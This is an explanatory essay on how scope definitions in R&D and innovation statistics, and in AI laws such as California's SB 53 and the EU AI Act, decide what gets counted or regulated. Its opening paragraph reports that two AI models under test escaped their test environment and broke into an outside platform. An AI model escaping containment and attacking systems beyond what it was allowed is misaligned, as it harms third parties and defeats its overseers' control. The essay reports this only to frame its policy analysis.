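# How definitions in statistics and law decide which AI systems are overseen

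## What a definition does in a survey and in a law

In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). California law already required developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but the state said this one did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

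Laws and official surveys both contain a scope definition, which sets out what they apply to. In a survey of research spending, the definition determines which work statisticians count. In an AI law, it determines which companies have duties, for which models, and which events a regulator hears about. Statisticians have worked on this problem for longer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, first issued the Frascati Manual, its guide to measuring research and development, in 1963, and the Oslo Manual, a similar guide for innovation, followed in 1992. Legislators began defining advanced AI models only in the 2020s, and the technology changes from month to month.

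### The four parts of a scope definition

Most scope definitions have a concept, a test used in its place, a threshold and a list of exclusions. California's law, SB 53, has all four.

The concept is whatever the drafters care about. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the concept is serious risk from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems". The worst of these risks, which the act calls catastrophic, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

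Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a model will pose such a risk, so the act relies on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what matters. The proxy for models is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and the proxy for companies is annual revenue. The act also has a qualitative test. The model must be a "foundation model", meaning that its developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to many distinct tasks.

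A threshold turns the proxy into a yes-or-no test. SB 53 sets one threshold at 10^26 operations and another at $500 million of revenue in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliated companies. A developer above the compute threshold has some duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model. A developer above both must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested before the act passed, described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools". In effect, it advised policymakers to start from the concept, by settling the desired outcome first and letting it guide the choice of number.

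Exclusions remove cases that would otherwise meet the definition. Under SB 53, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Exclusions often come from a different source than the rest of a definition. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exemptions for public information and federal activity among the amendments to the bill, so they reflect bargaining at least as much as any theory about which models are dangerous.

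Surveys have the same parts. In the European Union's Community Innovation Survey, the concept is innovation, and the test is a set of questions about whether a firm has introduced new or improved products or processes in the past three years. The threshold is ten employees, and the core of the survey excludes farming.

Judging the parts of a definition separately helps because their problems have different remedies. A legislature can change a number that is wrong, but no number will work if the proxy has stopped tracking the concept.

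### Under-inclusion and over-inclusion

Most definitions fail in two ways at once. They leave out some cases that their purpose would cover (under-inclusion) and take in others that it would not (over-inclusion).

An invented example shows how to measure them. Suppose that 200 AI models exist, 10 of them dangerous, and that a rule covers every model above some compute line. If 20 models are above the line and 6 of those are dangerous, the rule covers 60% of the dangerous models. The other 14 models it covers, or 70% of the 20, are harmless. The table shows how both figures change if the legislature moves the line, again with invented numbers.

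| Position of the line | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Share of dangerous models reached | Harmless share of models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 8 | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| Original | 20 | 6 | 60% | 70% |
| Lower | 50 | 9 | 90% | 82% |
| No line at all | 200 | 10 | 100% | 95% |

Lowering the compute threshold never reduces the share of dangerous models that the rule covers, because every model already covered stays covered. If dangerous models are rarer at lower levels of compute, it will usually also raise the share of covered models that are harmless. A legislature that changes only the threshold can therefore miss fewer dangerous models only by covering more harmless ones, or the reverse.

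Changing the test can work better than lowering the line. A capability test might also pick out 20 models, 9 of them dangerous. The rule would then cover 90% of the dangerous models, as it did with the lower line, and the share of harmless models among those it covers would fall to 55%. This makes measuring capability directly attractive, but the example assumes that someone has a test this good and the resources to run it on all 200 models.

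The percentages are not enough to determine which rule is best, because the two errors have different consequences. If the duty is to publish a few facts on a website, a harmless share of 70% means that fourteen companies have lost a little time. The same share is worse if the duty is expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models while developers train and evaluate them, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legislature that attaches heavier duties to a definition has more reason to worry about whom it covers by mistake. But a single missed model could in principle cause the kind of incident the law exists to address.

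The California Legislature made this tradeoff openly. In its findings, it said it aimed to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which limits over-inclusion. It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. So the under-inclusion was partly deliberate. Whether the tradeoff was a good one depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, an empirical question the findings leave open.

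### What a survey needs and what a law needs

Statisticians mostly want figures they can compare from year to year. If a statistics office widens its definition of research, recorded spending rises even if no laboratory has changed anything, and readers cannot tell growth from the change in definition. Offices therefore rarely revise definitions, and when they do, they announce the break and recalculate earlier years where the data allow. They can also tolerate considerable misclassification as long as it stays steady. A survey that misses a tenth of all research every year still gives the right growth rate. Some errors also cancel out, because one firm reports too much and another too little.

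A company's lawyers need to know whether it must publish a safety plan before the duty applies, using facts they already have, and the company pays the penalty if they are wrong. Errors in law also do not cancel out, because covering a harmless model does not make up for missing a dangerous one. Nor can a legislature easily apply a new definition to past years, since punishing a firm for last year's conduct under this year's definition would be unfair and often unlawful. The burden of a legal duty should also bear some relation to what a firm can carry and to the risk it creates. The revenue threshold in SB 53 helps match the burden to what a firm can carry, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

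A statistician can accept a somewhat vague concept if respondents interpret it the same way each year, while a legislator may prefer a crude number to a better concept that two judges would read differently.

Surveys and laws share a large weakness because both rely on people inside the firm to do most of the classifying. An accountant reads the instructions on a survey form and decides which projects count as research. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, enough compute, so it has to classify itself partly by its own plans. In both cases, people who did not write the definition must be able to use it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) apply the same requirement to AI regulation in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They say that non-specialists must be able to understand and administer a definition,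 which must still fit how engineers use the terms.

### Fixed rules and presumptions

A law that sets a threshold must also specify what follows from crossing it. Under a fixed rule, crossing the threshold alone determines how a model is classified. For example, SB 53 classifies any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, even if its developer can show that the model is weak.

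A presumption is a legal conclusion that holds unless somebody rebuts it. The EU's AI Act uses one for general-purpose AI models, its category for models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Above 10^25 operations, the act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring stricter duties. The provider may submit arguments that its model lacks those capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

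In the invented example, a presumption would let the developers of the 14 harmless models argue for an exemption. If 8 succeed, the rule covers 12 models, and the share of them that are harmless drops from 70% to 50%. The rule still covers 60% of the dangerous models, or 50% if the regulator wrongly exempts one. Rebuttal cannot extend the rule to the four dangerous models below the threshold, so the regulator needs a separate power to designate them.

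A presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, who knows the model best, and lets the law use a rougher proxy than would otherwise be fair. It also causes delay, reduces certainty, and probably gives some advantage to companies that can pay for good evidence. A fixed rule is cheaper to administer and more predictable, but its mistakes remain until the legislature amends it.

### Models, systems and the arithmetic of compute

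AI laws attach some duties to models and others to systems. An AI model is the trained mathematical object that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is software that people can use, built around one or more models. For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues define the model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that connects them, and the system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model behind it was GPT-3.5.

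The boundary can determine who is responsible and what a remedy achieves. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had led the model to produce the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used in training, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures. Those measures applied to the service, so whatever the model had already learned from the data may have remained in its parameters.

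Drafters have paid more attention to systems than to models. Sun and colleagues searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model". Many of the model definitions refer back to systems. SB 53, for example, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. An engineer would find that odd, but it probably does little harm in SB 53, because a compute threshold mostly determines which models the law covers.

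A threshold based on training compute describes the model. Two products built on the same model have the same training compute, even if one translates menus and the other can run commands on a company's network.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying or adding two numbers. Here it counts total work, as kilometres count distance. The similar abbreviation FLOPS, operations per second, is a speed. For language models a standard approximation gives the total:

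training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. The 6 comes from the steps of training. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, or four more. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

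6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 18 days to perform 6.2 × 10^24 operations. That total is below the EU's threshold and about one-sixteenth of California's.

The formula is accurate enough to show whether most models fall above or below a threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it should count only those parameters. The formula covers only the main training run, but SB 53 also counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which the model tries tasks and gets scored), so a developer near the threshold has to keep a running total. Outsiders often have to estimate both the parameter count and the number of tokens.

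### The main instruments

Five legal instruments supply most of the AI definitions in use or in dispute. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Signed 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024 | In force; duties apply in stages |
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
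| New York, RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; some duties start 1 January 2028 |

The New York dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. For Illinois, WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports the signing, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits take effect a year after the rest.

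The three state laws are very similar. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amended RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed, largely follows California's law. The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same 10^26 threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer almost word for word, along with the exclusions from catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to work as a national standard in practice, because developers of such models operate in all three states. Companies are therefore spared from classifying their models three different ways, but a dangerous model that falls outside California's definition will usually fall outside the other two as well.

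## Research and development: how statisticians drew the line

Governments surveyed research for about forty years before they agreed on a definition. In 1920 the US National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science, published a directory of about 300 industrial laboratories that "by a liberal interpretation" did any research, so in practice each firm decided for itself what counted. Godin (2007), in *What is Science?*, a history of the official statistics, found that a 1941 US study still left that decision to respondents. Canada's first survey of industrial laboratories contained no definition of research.

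This probably did little harm at first, because the early surveys were mostly lists. Canada, for example, wanted a directory of firms that could do war work. If a list includes a laboratory that only tests paint, its users can find that out with a telephone call. Readers of a total, however, cannot see what went into it.

### From lists to totals

Early American estimates of basic research, meaning research without a practical aim, varied widely. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, whose report *Science: The Endless Frontier* became the blueprint for American science policy, estimated that the country spent nearly six times as much on applied research as on basic research, which puts basic research at about 14% of the two combined. He had counted all university research as basic and all industrial and government research as applied. Two years later J. R. Steelman, an adviser to President Truman, sent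 government departments a questionnaire with separate categories and arrived at about 4%. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, surveyed every sector in the 1950s and found 9.1%. The years and totals behind these percentages differ, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from definitions, but the share is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds between 1945 and 1947.

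R. N. Anthony of Harvard Business School, who surveyed industrial research for the Department of Defense in the early 1950s, estimated that firms' accounting practices could change the figures for research spending by up to 20%. Firms also disagreed about whether testing, pilot plants, design and market studies were research. Anthony drew up a list that counted pilot plants and design as development but excluded market research, legal work, technical services and production. The NSF extended his scheme to the whole economy, though it admitted that its industrial surveys from before 1957 were not comparable with later ones. In 1959 K. Arnow of the NSF remarked that even if "by some miracle" all respondents shared the same definitions, they would still be working from different budgets, project reports and production records.

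### What the experts agreed at Frascati

By 1960 several countries ran broadly similar surveys, and the OECD set out to standardise them. The OECD says experts reached agreement in the Italian town of Frascati in 1962, but a description of the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2002* (2007) dates the meeting to June 1963.

The first edition of the Frascati Manual defined basic research, applied research and development, but not research and development (R&D) as a whole. Instead, it contrasted novelty with routine: "Insofar as the activity follows an established routine pattern it is not R&D." The second edition, in 1970, gave a general definition of R&D as "creative work undertaken on a systematic basis" to increase scientific and technical knowledge and to devise new applications. *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation of official texts, reproduces a later version that omits the words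 "scientific and technical" and includes knowledge of "man, culture and society", which brings in the social sciences and humanities.

Counting development together with research affected the totals more than any other decision. In the NSF's surveys, development made up 68.3% of American R&D spending. Several economists thought it would be more accurate to leave development out, or at least count it separately. Simon Kuznets called it "a job of adjustment" and denied that it was original invention, and David Novick of the RAND Corporation wanted statisticians to stop treating research and development as one thing. According to Godin, statisticians kept development in because it mattered so much to industry, the military and science policy.

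### The five criteria and their hard cases

The current edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of available knowledge. The OECD regards this definition as covering the same activities as before. The main addition is a set of five criteria, all of which an activity must meet to count as R&D.

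| Criterion | What it requires | What fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | In business, findings new to the firm and not already in use in its industry | Copying or reverse engineering an existing product |
| Creative | New concepts or ideas that improve on existing knowledge | A routine change to a product |
| Uncertain | No one can fix the outcome, cost or time precisely at the outset | A pre-production unit built to obtain a certificate |
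| Systematic | A plan, a budget, and records of the process and the outcome | Tinkering that leaves no records |
| Transferable or reproducible | Other researchers could use or repeat the results | Know-how that stays in the researchers' heads |

A failed project can still qualify as research and development. If a company shows that a promising compound does not work and records the result, it has added to knowledge, and other researchers can avoid repeating the attempt.

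Whether work on a prototype counts as R&D depends mainly on the criterion of uncertainty. A company developing a pump for corrosive liquids needs several prototypes to try out with different chemicals, and any failure leads to changes in the design. This work counts as R&D until the engineers have made the necessary modifications and the tests are satisfactory. Building several more pumps afterwards to meet an urgent order does not count, even if the same engineers do it.

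Whether a pilot plant counts as R&D depends on its purpose. A small chemical works built to gather engineering data counts, and it can sell everything it makes without losing that status. It stops counting once it becomes an ordinary production unit, even if the equipment stays the same. An outsider could not tell the difference by looking at the plant, so statisticians rely on what the firm reports about its purpose.

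Some projects are both experimental and useful from the start, such as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers. The OECD attributes to R&D only the additional cost that comes from the experimental part, so somebody has to estimate what a conventional icebreaker would have cost. Military aircraft are even harder to classify, because a manufacturer may need up to ten more airframes after the first test flights to fit the aircraft into a wider defence system. Part of that work is new and part is routine, and the OECD leaves the boundary to "engineering judgement".

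Routine testing is not R&D because it does not meet the criteria of novelty and uncertainty. A blood test at a medical check does not count, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug does. Routine tests are excluded even when research staff carry them out.

For clinical trials, the OECD largely replaced case-by-case judgment with a convention. Phases 1, 2 and 3, which come before permission to manufacture a drug, can count as R&D. Phase 4 trials, which continue after approval, count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. This convention is close to a legal presumption. It will sometimes be wrong, since a phase 3 trial may confirm what everybody expected, but two countries that follow it will classify the same trial the same way.

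### Software and machine learning

Software development counts as R&D when completing the project depends on a scientific or technological advance and the project aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. Developing a new encryption technique qualifies, but adding standard encryption to a product or building a website with existing tools does not. Doubt about whether customers will buy the product does not count as a technological uncertainty.

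These distinctions now affect a large share of reported R&D spending. According to the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), nearly 43% of the $634 billion that American businesses spent on R&D in 2021 went to software products or software embedded in other products. If firms had wrongly counted a tenth of that as R&D, the national business total would be about $27 billion, or 4%, too high. The 43% is a generous figure because the survey asked firms to include the full cost of any R&D project with software applications, even if it had other applications too.

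Software is hard to classify partly because developers usually keep experimenting after they start selling it, watching how it performs and changing it, often many times. Amazon has declined to report R&D separately in its public accounts, telling the US Securities and Exchange Commission that any dividing line "would be imprecise and inconsistent" with how it innovates. The OECD notes that Amazon's public position may not reflect what it reports confidentially to statisticians, but sees it as a sign of a wider problem.

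The draft also applies the criteria to machine learning, stage by stage. Collecting and labelling data counts as R&D only if the work is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project, so a firm should leave out data preparation that also serves its ordinary business. Building and training a model is usually experimental development at best, even if the people doing it call it research. The OECD compares evaluation before release to a phase 3 trial and deployment to a phase 4 trial. Whether either stage counts as R&D depends on what kind of uncertainty the work resolves. The presumption against counting work as R&D is strongest for monitoring and maintenance.

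Because the criteria refer to existing knowledge, an activity can stop counting as R&D even if it doesn't change. The OECD expects that automation may turn much of machine-learning development into routine work, which would make it unclear whether firms should still record it as R&D. Recorded R&D could then fall even as companies trained more models.

### How "systematic" came to mean "organised"

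Godin argues that the word "systematic" in the definition gradually changed its meaning. It once described research that followed the scientific method or searched for general laws, but he argues that it came to describe an institution with staff and a budget. Between about 1915 and 1935, research directors at companies such as Kodak, AT&T and General Electric published many books and articles about organising industrial research, and the National Research Council campaigned for firms to set up laboratories. By 1940 a US government study was contrasting the "random" discoveries of independent inventors with the systematic work of corporate laboratories.

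Survey practice reinforced this. Anthony counted almost 3,000 industrial research organisations in the United States, but more than half employed fewer than 15 people, and many of those did mostly quality control. He therefore concentrated on laboratories with somewhat more than 15 employees. Later surveys generally covered every large performer and only a sample of the small ones, or none. Statisticians did this because surveying all of a country's tens of thousands of firms would be very expensive, and because only large firms with a separate laboratory had precise accounts of their research spending.

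The best evidence that this distorted the totals comes from the economist Alfred Kleinknecht, who in the 1980s ran his own survey of industrial R&D and compared it with a government survey. In small and medium-sized firms, he found four times as many person-years of R&D as the government survey did. Overall, the official survey had underestimated R&D by as much as 33%, mainly because small firms tend to do research informally, mixed in with other work and without a budget for it. This is one researcher's estimate, and firms encouraged to report informal work may also include some ordinary engineering. Still, the gap in small firms is so large that over-reporting probably does not explain all of it.

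The OECD discussed the problem when it revised the manual in the early 1990s. It considered deleting "systematic" from the definition but kept it because the word helped exclude activities that were not R&D. It also rejected a proposal to add "permanent and organised". Instead, it set a minimum for core R&D equivalent to one person working full-time for a year. Kleinknecht estimated that a third of firms, and half of service firms, fell below that level.

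Godin's history of the word "systematic" is persuasive for the United States, but his evidence about the OECD is less direct. The clearest statement that occasional and scattered work should not count comes from a study for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The OECD had not defined the word in any edition when Godin was writing. Its 2015 definition, which meets part of his criticism, requires that the work be planned and that someone keep records. Occasional projects qualify, and a small firm need only assign one or more people, including a researcher, to a practical problem.

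But the requirement for records remains, and it still favours firms with a research department. The OECD observes that small engineering companies often put their R&D under "design and drawing", and that service companies sometimes fail to recognise theirs. In its software guidance, the OECD justifies the requirement by pointing out that work without a plan or budget is hard to trace and unsuitable for measurement. This part of the definition therefore reflects what statisticians can count at least as much as what research is.

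### The activities left outside

Godin's other argument is about work that supports research without being research. The first Frascati Manual called these "related scientific activities" and listed four kinds: scientific information, training and education, data collection, and testing and standardisation. Surveys were to exclude any of these activities that did not directly serve R&D.

Earlier surveys had been less strict. In 1938 a US government committee counted the collection and analysis of statistical and mapping data as research if it would probably lead to new knowledge. The committee reported that this was one of the most disputed parts of its definition. It suspected critics of trying to separate "higher" from "lower" orders of research without admitting it. Godin thinks the same attitude explains much of what followed. Statisticians and officials assumed that scientists did the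 important work and that assistants collected the data and ran the tests.

For a time, some governments measured these activities. Canada found in 1947 that routine analysis and testing made up 12% of its government's scientific activities. For 1953–54, the NSF put related activities at $199 million, or 7.8% of federal scientific activities, with data collection making up nearly 70% of that amount. It believed it had underestimated the cost of disseminating scientific information by a factor of at least three. Later surveys covered only scientific information and, for a shorter period, data collection. The NSF stopped publishing the figures after 1978, partly because these two categories made up only 1% or 2% of the federal total and did not seem worth surveying.

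That is a reasonable reason to drop a question, but weak evidence that the activities were unimportant. The later figures left out testing and training and covered only the federal government. The OECD had also acknowledged in the first edition that some countries might spend more on related activities than on R&D, and had advised those countries to consider surveying the related activities first.

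The OECD said it excluded related activities "to attain international comparability in the narrower field of R&D" before attempting anything wider, and it expected further standards to follow. In 1967 it concluded that measuring related activities would require a special study group, but it never created one. The 1970 edition extended the list of exclusions to seven classes and presented "the conventions to be used to exclude them".

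In 1978 UNESCO's member countries adopted a recommendation to measure education, training and scientific services alongside R&D, partly because developing countries often adapted foreign technology and did little research of their own. The Soviet Union already counted training, design and museums as "science". UNESCO tested a guide to statistics on scientific information in seven countries, but experts who met in 1985 reported that few governments considered the subject urgent and that the definition was hard to interpret. By then the United States had left UNESCO, and the work had lost much of its money and staff as a result. In 1986 UNESCO's head of science statistics judged the full programme too expensive to be practical.

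Godin stresses ideology and rivalry between the two organisations. The record he assembles also supports a simpler explanation, that the work was expensive and few governments wanted the results. Both may be right, since governments are less willing to pay for figures about activities they regard as secondary.

Statisticians also had good reason to fear inflated totals, because data collection, testing, space programmes and mineral exploration are so expensive that including them could greatly increase a country's recorded R&D. The OECD therefore has detailed rules about them. A laboratory library that mainly serves researchers counts as R&D, but a documentation centre open to all of a firm's staff does not, even if it is in the same building. A quarterly unemployment survey does not count even if economists use it for research, unless they had to pay for the data.

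The exclusion affects how governments see their own choices. If a ministry moves money from a geological survey to a university laboratory, recorded R&D rises. The figure does not show that the laboratory may depend on the survey's maps. No regular series covers related activities, so a cut in mapping or testing will not appear in the statistics that science ministers usually discuss.

### What the figure came to govern

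Politicians began using the figure for research spending before it had a standard definition. In his 1947 report, Steelman measured national effort by research spending as a share of GDP and proposed numerical targets for the next ten years. Such targets are now common, and the European Union's is 3% of GDP.

Once a government sets a target for R&D spending, the boundary of what is counted can determine whether the target is met. Suppose a country records R&D of 2.4% of GDP and aims for 3%. If its survey misses a fifth of R&D spending, the country has already reached the target (2.4 ÷ 0.8 = 3.0). Its government could announce success as soon as the statistics office surveyed small firms properly, even though no one had done any more research.

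The definition of R&D also affects GDP. The 2008 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies, reclassified R&D spending from an expense, like electricity, to an investment that creates a stock of knowledge. GDP includes investment but leaves out what firms use up in production. If companies in an economy with a GDP of 100 spend 2 on research for their own use, the new treatment raises GDP to about 102. Classifying a pilot plant as still experimental can therefore raise a country's measured GDP very slightly.

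The accounts have their own categories, which do not always match the manual's. Mineral exploration also counts as investment, but in a separate category. Software has counted as investment since the 1993 standard, and R&D that produces software is still recorded as software investment. Statisticians have to identify this overlap or they may count the same spending twice.

The OECD describes the definitions in its *Frascati Manual 1963* (1963) as a common language for policy and administration. Tax authorities use versions of them to decide who qualifies for relief, and the records that firms keep for this purpose can affect their answers to surveys. The OECD tells readers of the 2015 edition that its definitions are for measurement. A ministry or tax office that adopts them for other purposes also adopts exclusions that statisticians chose partly to save money and keep figures comparable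 across countries.

### How the manual changes now

The OECD has revised the manual six times. The 2015 revision took two years and involved a public consultation and more than 120 experts from nearly 40 countries and international organisations. Between editions, the OECD's online *Annexes to the Frascati Manual for collecting and reporting data* add and update guidance.

The software guidance followed this quicker route. The OECD released the draft in February 2025 and took comments until the end of March. The final version, also called *Implications of software development for R&D measurement*, appeared in June as a supplement to the 2015 edition and left that edition's definition and five criteria unchanged. In the draft, the OECD's expert group wrote that it did not envisage a wholesale revision "for the time being".

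The group identified one question that a supplement could not settle. The manual requires scientific or technical uncertainty, but when software changes how people work or deal with one another, its social effect may be the most uncertain thing about it. The group suggested leaving this question to a future major update or to a meeting such as the OECD's Blue Sky Forum on science and innovation data, which takes place every ten years and was most recently scheduled for September 2026.

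## Innovation and AI use: what a survey question takes in

Innovation statistics count a company that copies a competitor's product as innovative, as long as the product is new to that company. The copying is not R&D under the Frascati criteria, because the industry already has the knowledge. Innovation is deliberately defined more broadly. According to the OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, the current guide to measuring innovation, it often requires no R&D and includes the spread of existing technologies through an economy.

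### An activity or a result

People use the word "innovation" both for an activity and for its result. A firm that spends three years developing a battery and then gives up has been innovating but has produced no innovation. People also disagree about whom an innovation has to be new to. A supermarket that installs its first self-service checkouts has changed how it works, even if its competitors have had them for years. If statisticians counted only what was new to the world, very few firms would qualify, and many could not say whether they did, although they usually know whether something differs from what they did before.

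Godin, the historian of R&D statistics, called innovation a "fuzzy concept". In his account, early researchers tried to count innovations, while official surveys came to focus on what firms do, an approach closer to the R&D surveys that statisticians already ran. Nieminen and Lehtoranta used the same phrase in the title of a chapter in a 2015 Finnish book on innovation statistics, and added "with extending scope".

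The OECD now has a separate definition for each meaning. Innovation activities are everything a firm does that is intended to produce an innovation. A business innovation is a "new or improved product or business process" that differs significantly from what the firm had before and that the firm has put on the market or into use. The company with the abandoned battery is therefore "innovation-active" but not "innovative". A reader who sees only the share of innovation-active firms could easily mistake it for the share that introduced an innovation.

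Measuring innovation by firm has some odd effects. The OECD counts an innovation when a subsidiary adopts a process that its parent company developed and already uses, but not when one division of a firm adopts a process from another. Five subsidiaries that copy their parent's scheduling system therefore add five innovative firms to the statistics, but would add none if they were divisions.

The word "significantly" is harder to apply. The OECD describes the boundary as "unavoidably subjective" because the same improvement to an online service could be minor for a large research-intensive firm and significant for a small one elsewhere. Two firms that make the same change can therefore give different answers to the survey question and both be correct.

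### How the definition widened

The first edition of the Oslo Manual, in 1992, covered only new or significantly improved "technological" products and processes in manufacturing. Policymakers wanted evidence about innovation, and an OECD group of national experts approved the guidelines in Oslo. Statisticians used them for the first Community Innovation Survey in Europe and for similar surveys in Australia and Canada.

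In 1997 the OECD and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, added several service industries, drawing on lessons from these surveys. They kept the word "technological" and discussed other kinds of innovation only in an annex. This edition broadened the range of firms covered more than the definition of innovation, which can lower the measured share of innovative firms. In the EU's survey for 1994–96, about half of manufacturers reported an innovation, compared with about two-fifths of service firms. Including service firms therefore lowers the overall share, even if every manufacturer gives the same answer as before.

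In the 2005 edition, the OECD and Eurostat dropped the link between innovation and technological change and added organisational and marketing innovation. A firm that had only reorganised its departments or redesigned its packaging could now count as innovative. The two organisations made the change because a service firm could greatly improve its customers' experience without any new technology, and because countries at very different levels of development were by then running innovation surveys.

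Counting more types of innovation can only raise the share of firms that have at least one. In the EU, the share of firms reporting innovation activity rose from about two-fifths in the mid-2000s, when the headline figure covered only products and processes, to about half once it included more types. Firms rarely change that much between two surveys, so most of the increase probably came from the broader definition.

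The 2018 edition reduced the four types to two, product innovation and business process innovation. The OECD made this change after cognitive testing, in which researchers check how respondents understand a question, because the list of four was too complicated. Organisational and marketing changes mostly moved into the new business process category, which covers six functions of a firm. The OECD also added a general definition for governments, charities and households, as many users of the manual had requested. Because the scope of the business definition changed little, the EU share stayed at about half.

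### Two surveys, two totals for R&D

Firms also report their R&D spending in innovation surveys, but the totals did not match those from R&D surveys. In 2000 an OECD paper analysed the causes of the difference in nine countries.

Much of the difference comes from which firms statisticians survey. Innovation surveys use a sample that represents all firms, so they can pick up the informal research in small companies that R&D surveys tend to miss. But statisticians then have to scale up the answers. If the sample contains one in twenty small firms, and one of these reports €1 million of R&D, it adds €20 million to the national total. A few unusual or mistaken answers can therefore raise or lower the total a lot.

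Different people may also answer the two surveys. A research director or an accountant with project records may fill in the R&D form, while a general manager may complete the innovation form, where R&D is one type of spending among several. That manager may count ordinary design work as R&D, or leave out research done inside a production department. The R&D survey is probably better for measuring the large laboratories that account for most spending, and the innovation survey for finding out how many small firms do any research.

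The OECD now advises statistics offices not to combine R&D and innovation surveys, because the design of a questionnaire influences the answers. A firm without a laboratory that receives a form mainly about R&D may well decide that the innovation questions do not apply to it either.

### Whether the definition is too broad

A broad definition of innovation can be useful even if it counts half of all firms as active, because a narrower one would mostly measure which countries have large manufacturers and research laboratories. In rich countries most people work in services, where improvements are often better ways to deliver something. In poorer countries, firms often raise productivity by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. The 2005 edition included an annex on developing countries for this reason, and the OECD wanted the 2018 edition to suit both rich and poorer countries.

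This is a good argument for counting such changes, but a weaker one for adding them all together. A firm that develops a new vaccine and a firm that starts taking orders online each count as one innovative firm. *How Innovative Are Innovations?*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, recommends asking firms about one specific innovation in one line of business, including how useful and technologically significant it is and how easily others could imitate it. That would keep the broad definition and let users of the statistics select the part they care about. It would also make the form longer, and the answers would still be firms' opinions of their own work.

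### How the US Census Bureau asks about AI

Statisticians who measure AI use face the same difficulty more acutely, because the technology changes between surveys. Software companies add AI features to products their customers already own, and some advertise AI in products that barely use it. The ITU's slides on the European surveys, *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), list "what counts as AI?" and balancing relevance against a consistent time series among the main difficulties.

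The main official source on AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample has about 1.2 million businesses, and the Bureau contacts a sixth of them every two weeks. From September 2023 the survey asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, explains that the Bureau chose this conservative wording to capture significant use. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, reports that 4.6% of firms answered yes at the beginning of 2024 and 10% in September 2025.

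The wording left out companies that used AI only to answer customers' questions or screen job applicants. On 17 November 2025 the Census Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". Officials had already told the White House budget office that they were widening coverage beyond production in a filing about a longer set of AI questions, the *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025). They noted that federal agencies, researchers and the national media were strongly interested in the AI data.

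*The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the payments company Ramp, reports that a Bureau economist who worked on the survey opposed the new wording because the Bureau could no longer track growth since 2023. Ramp supported the change, arguing that AI in the back office matters too.

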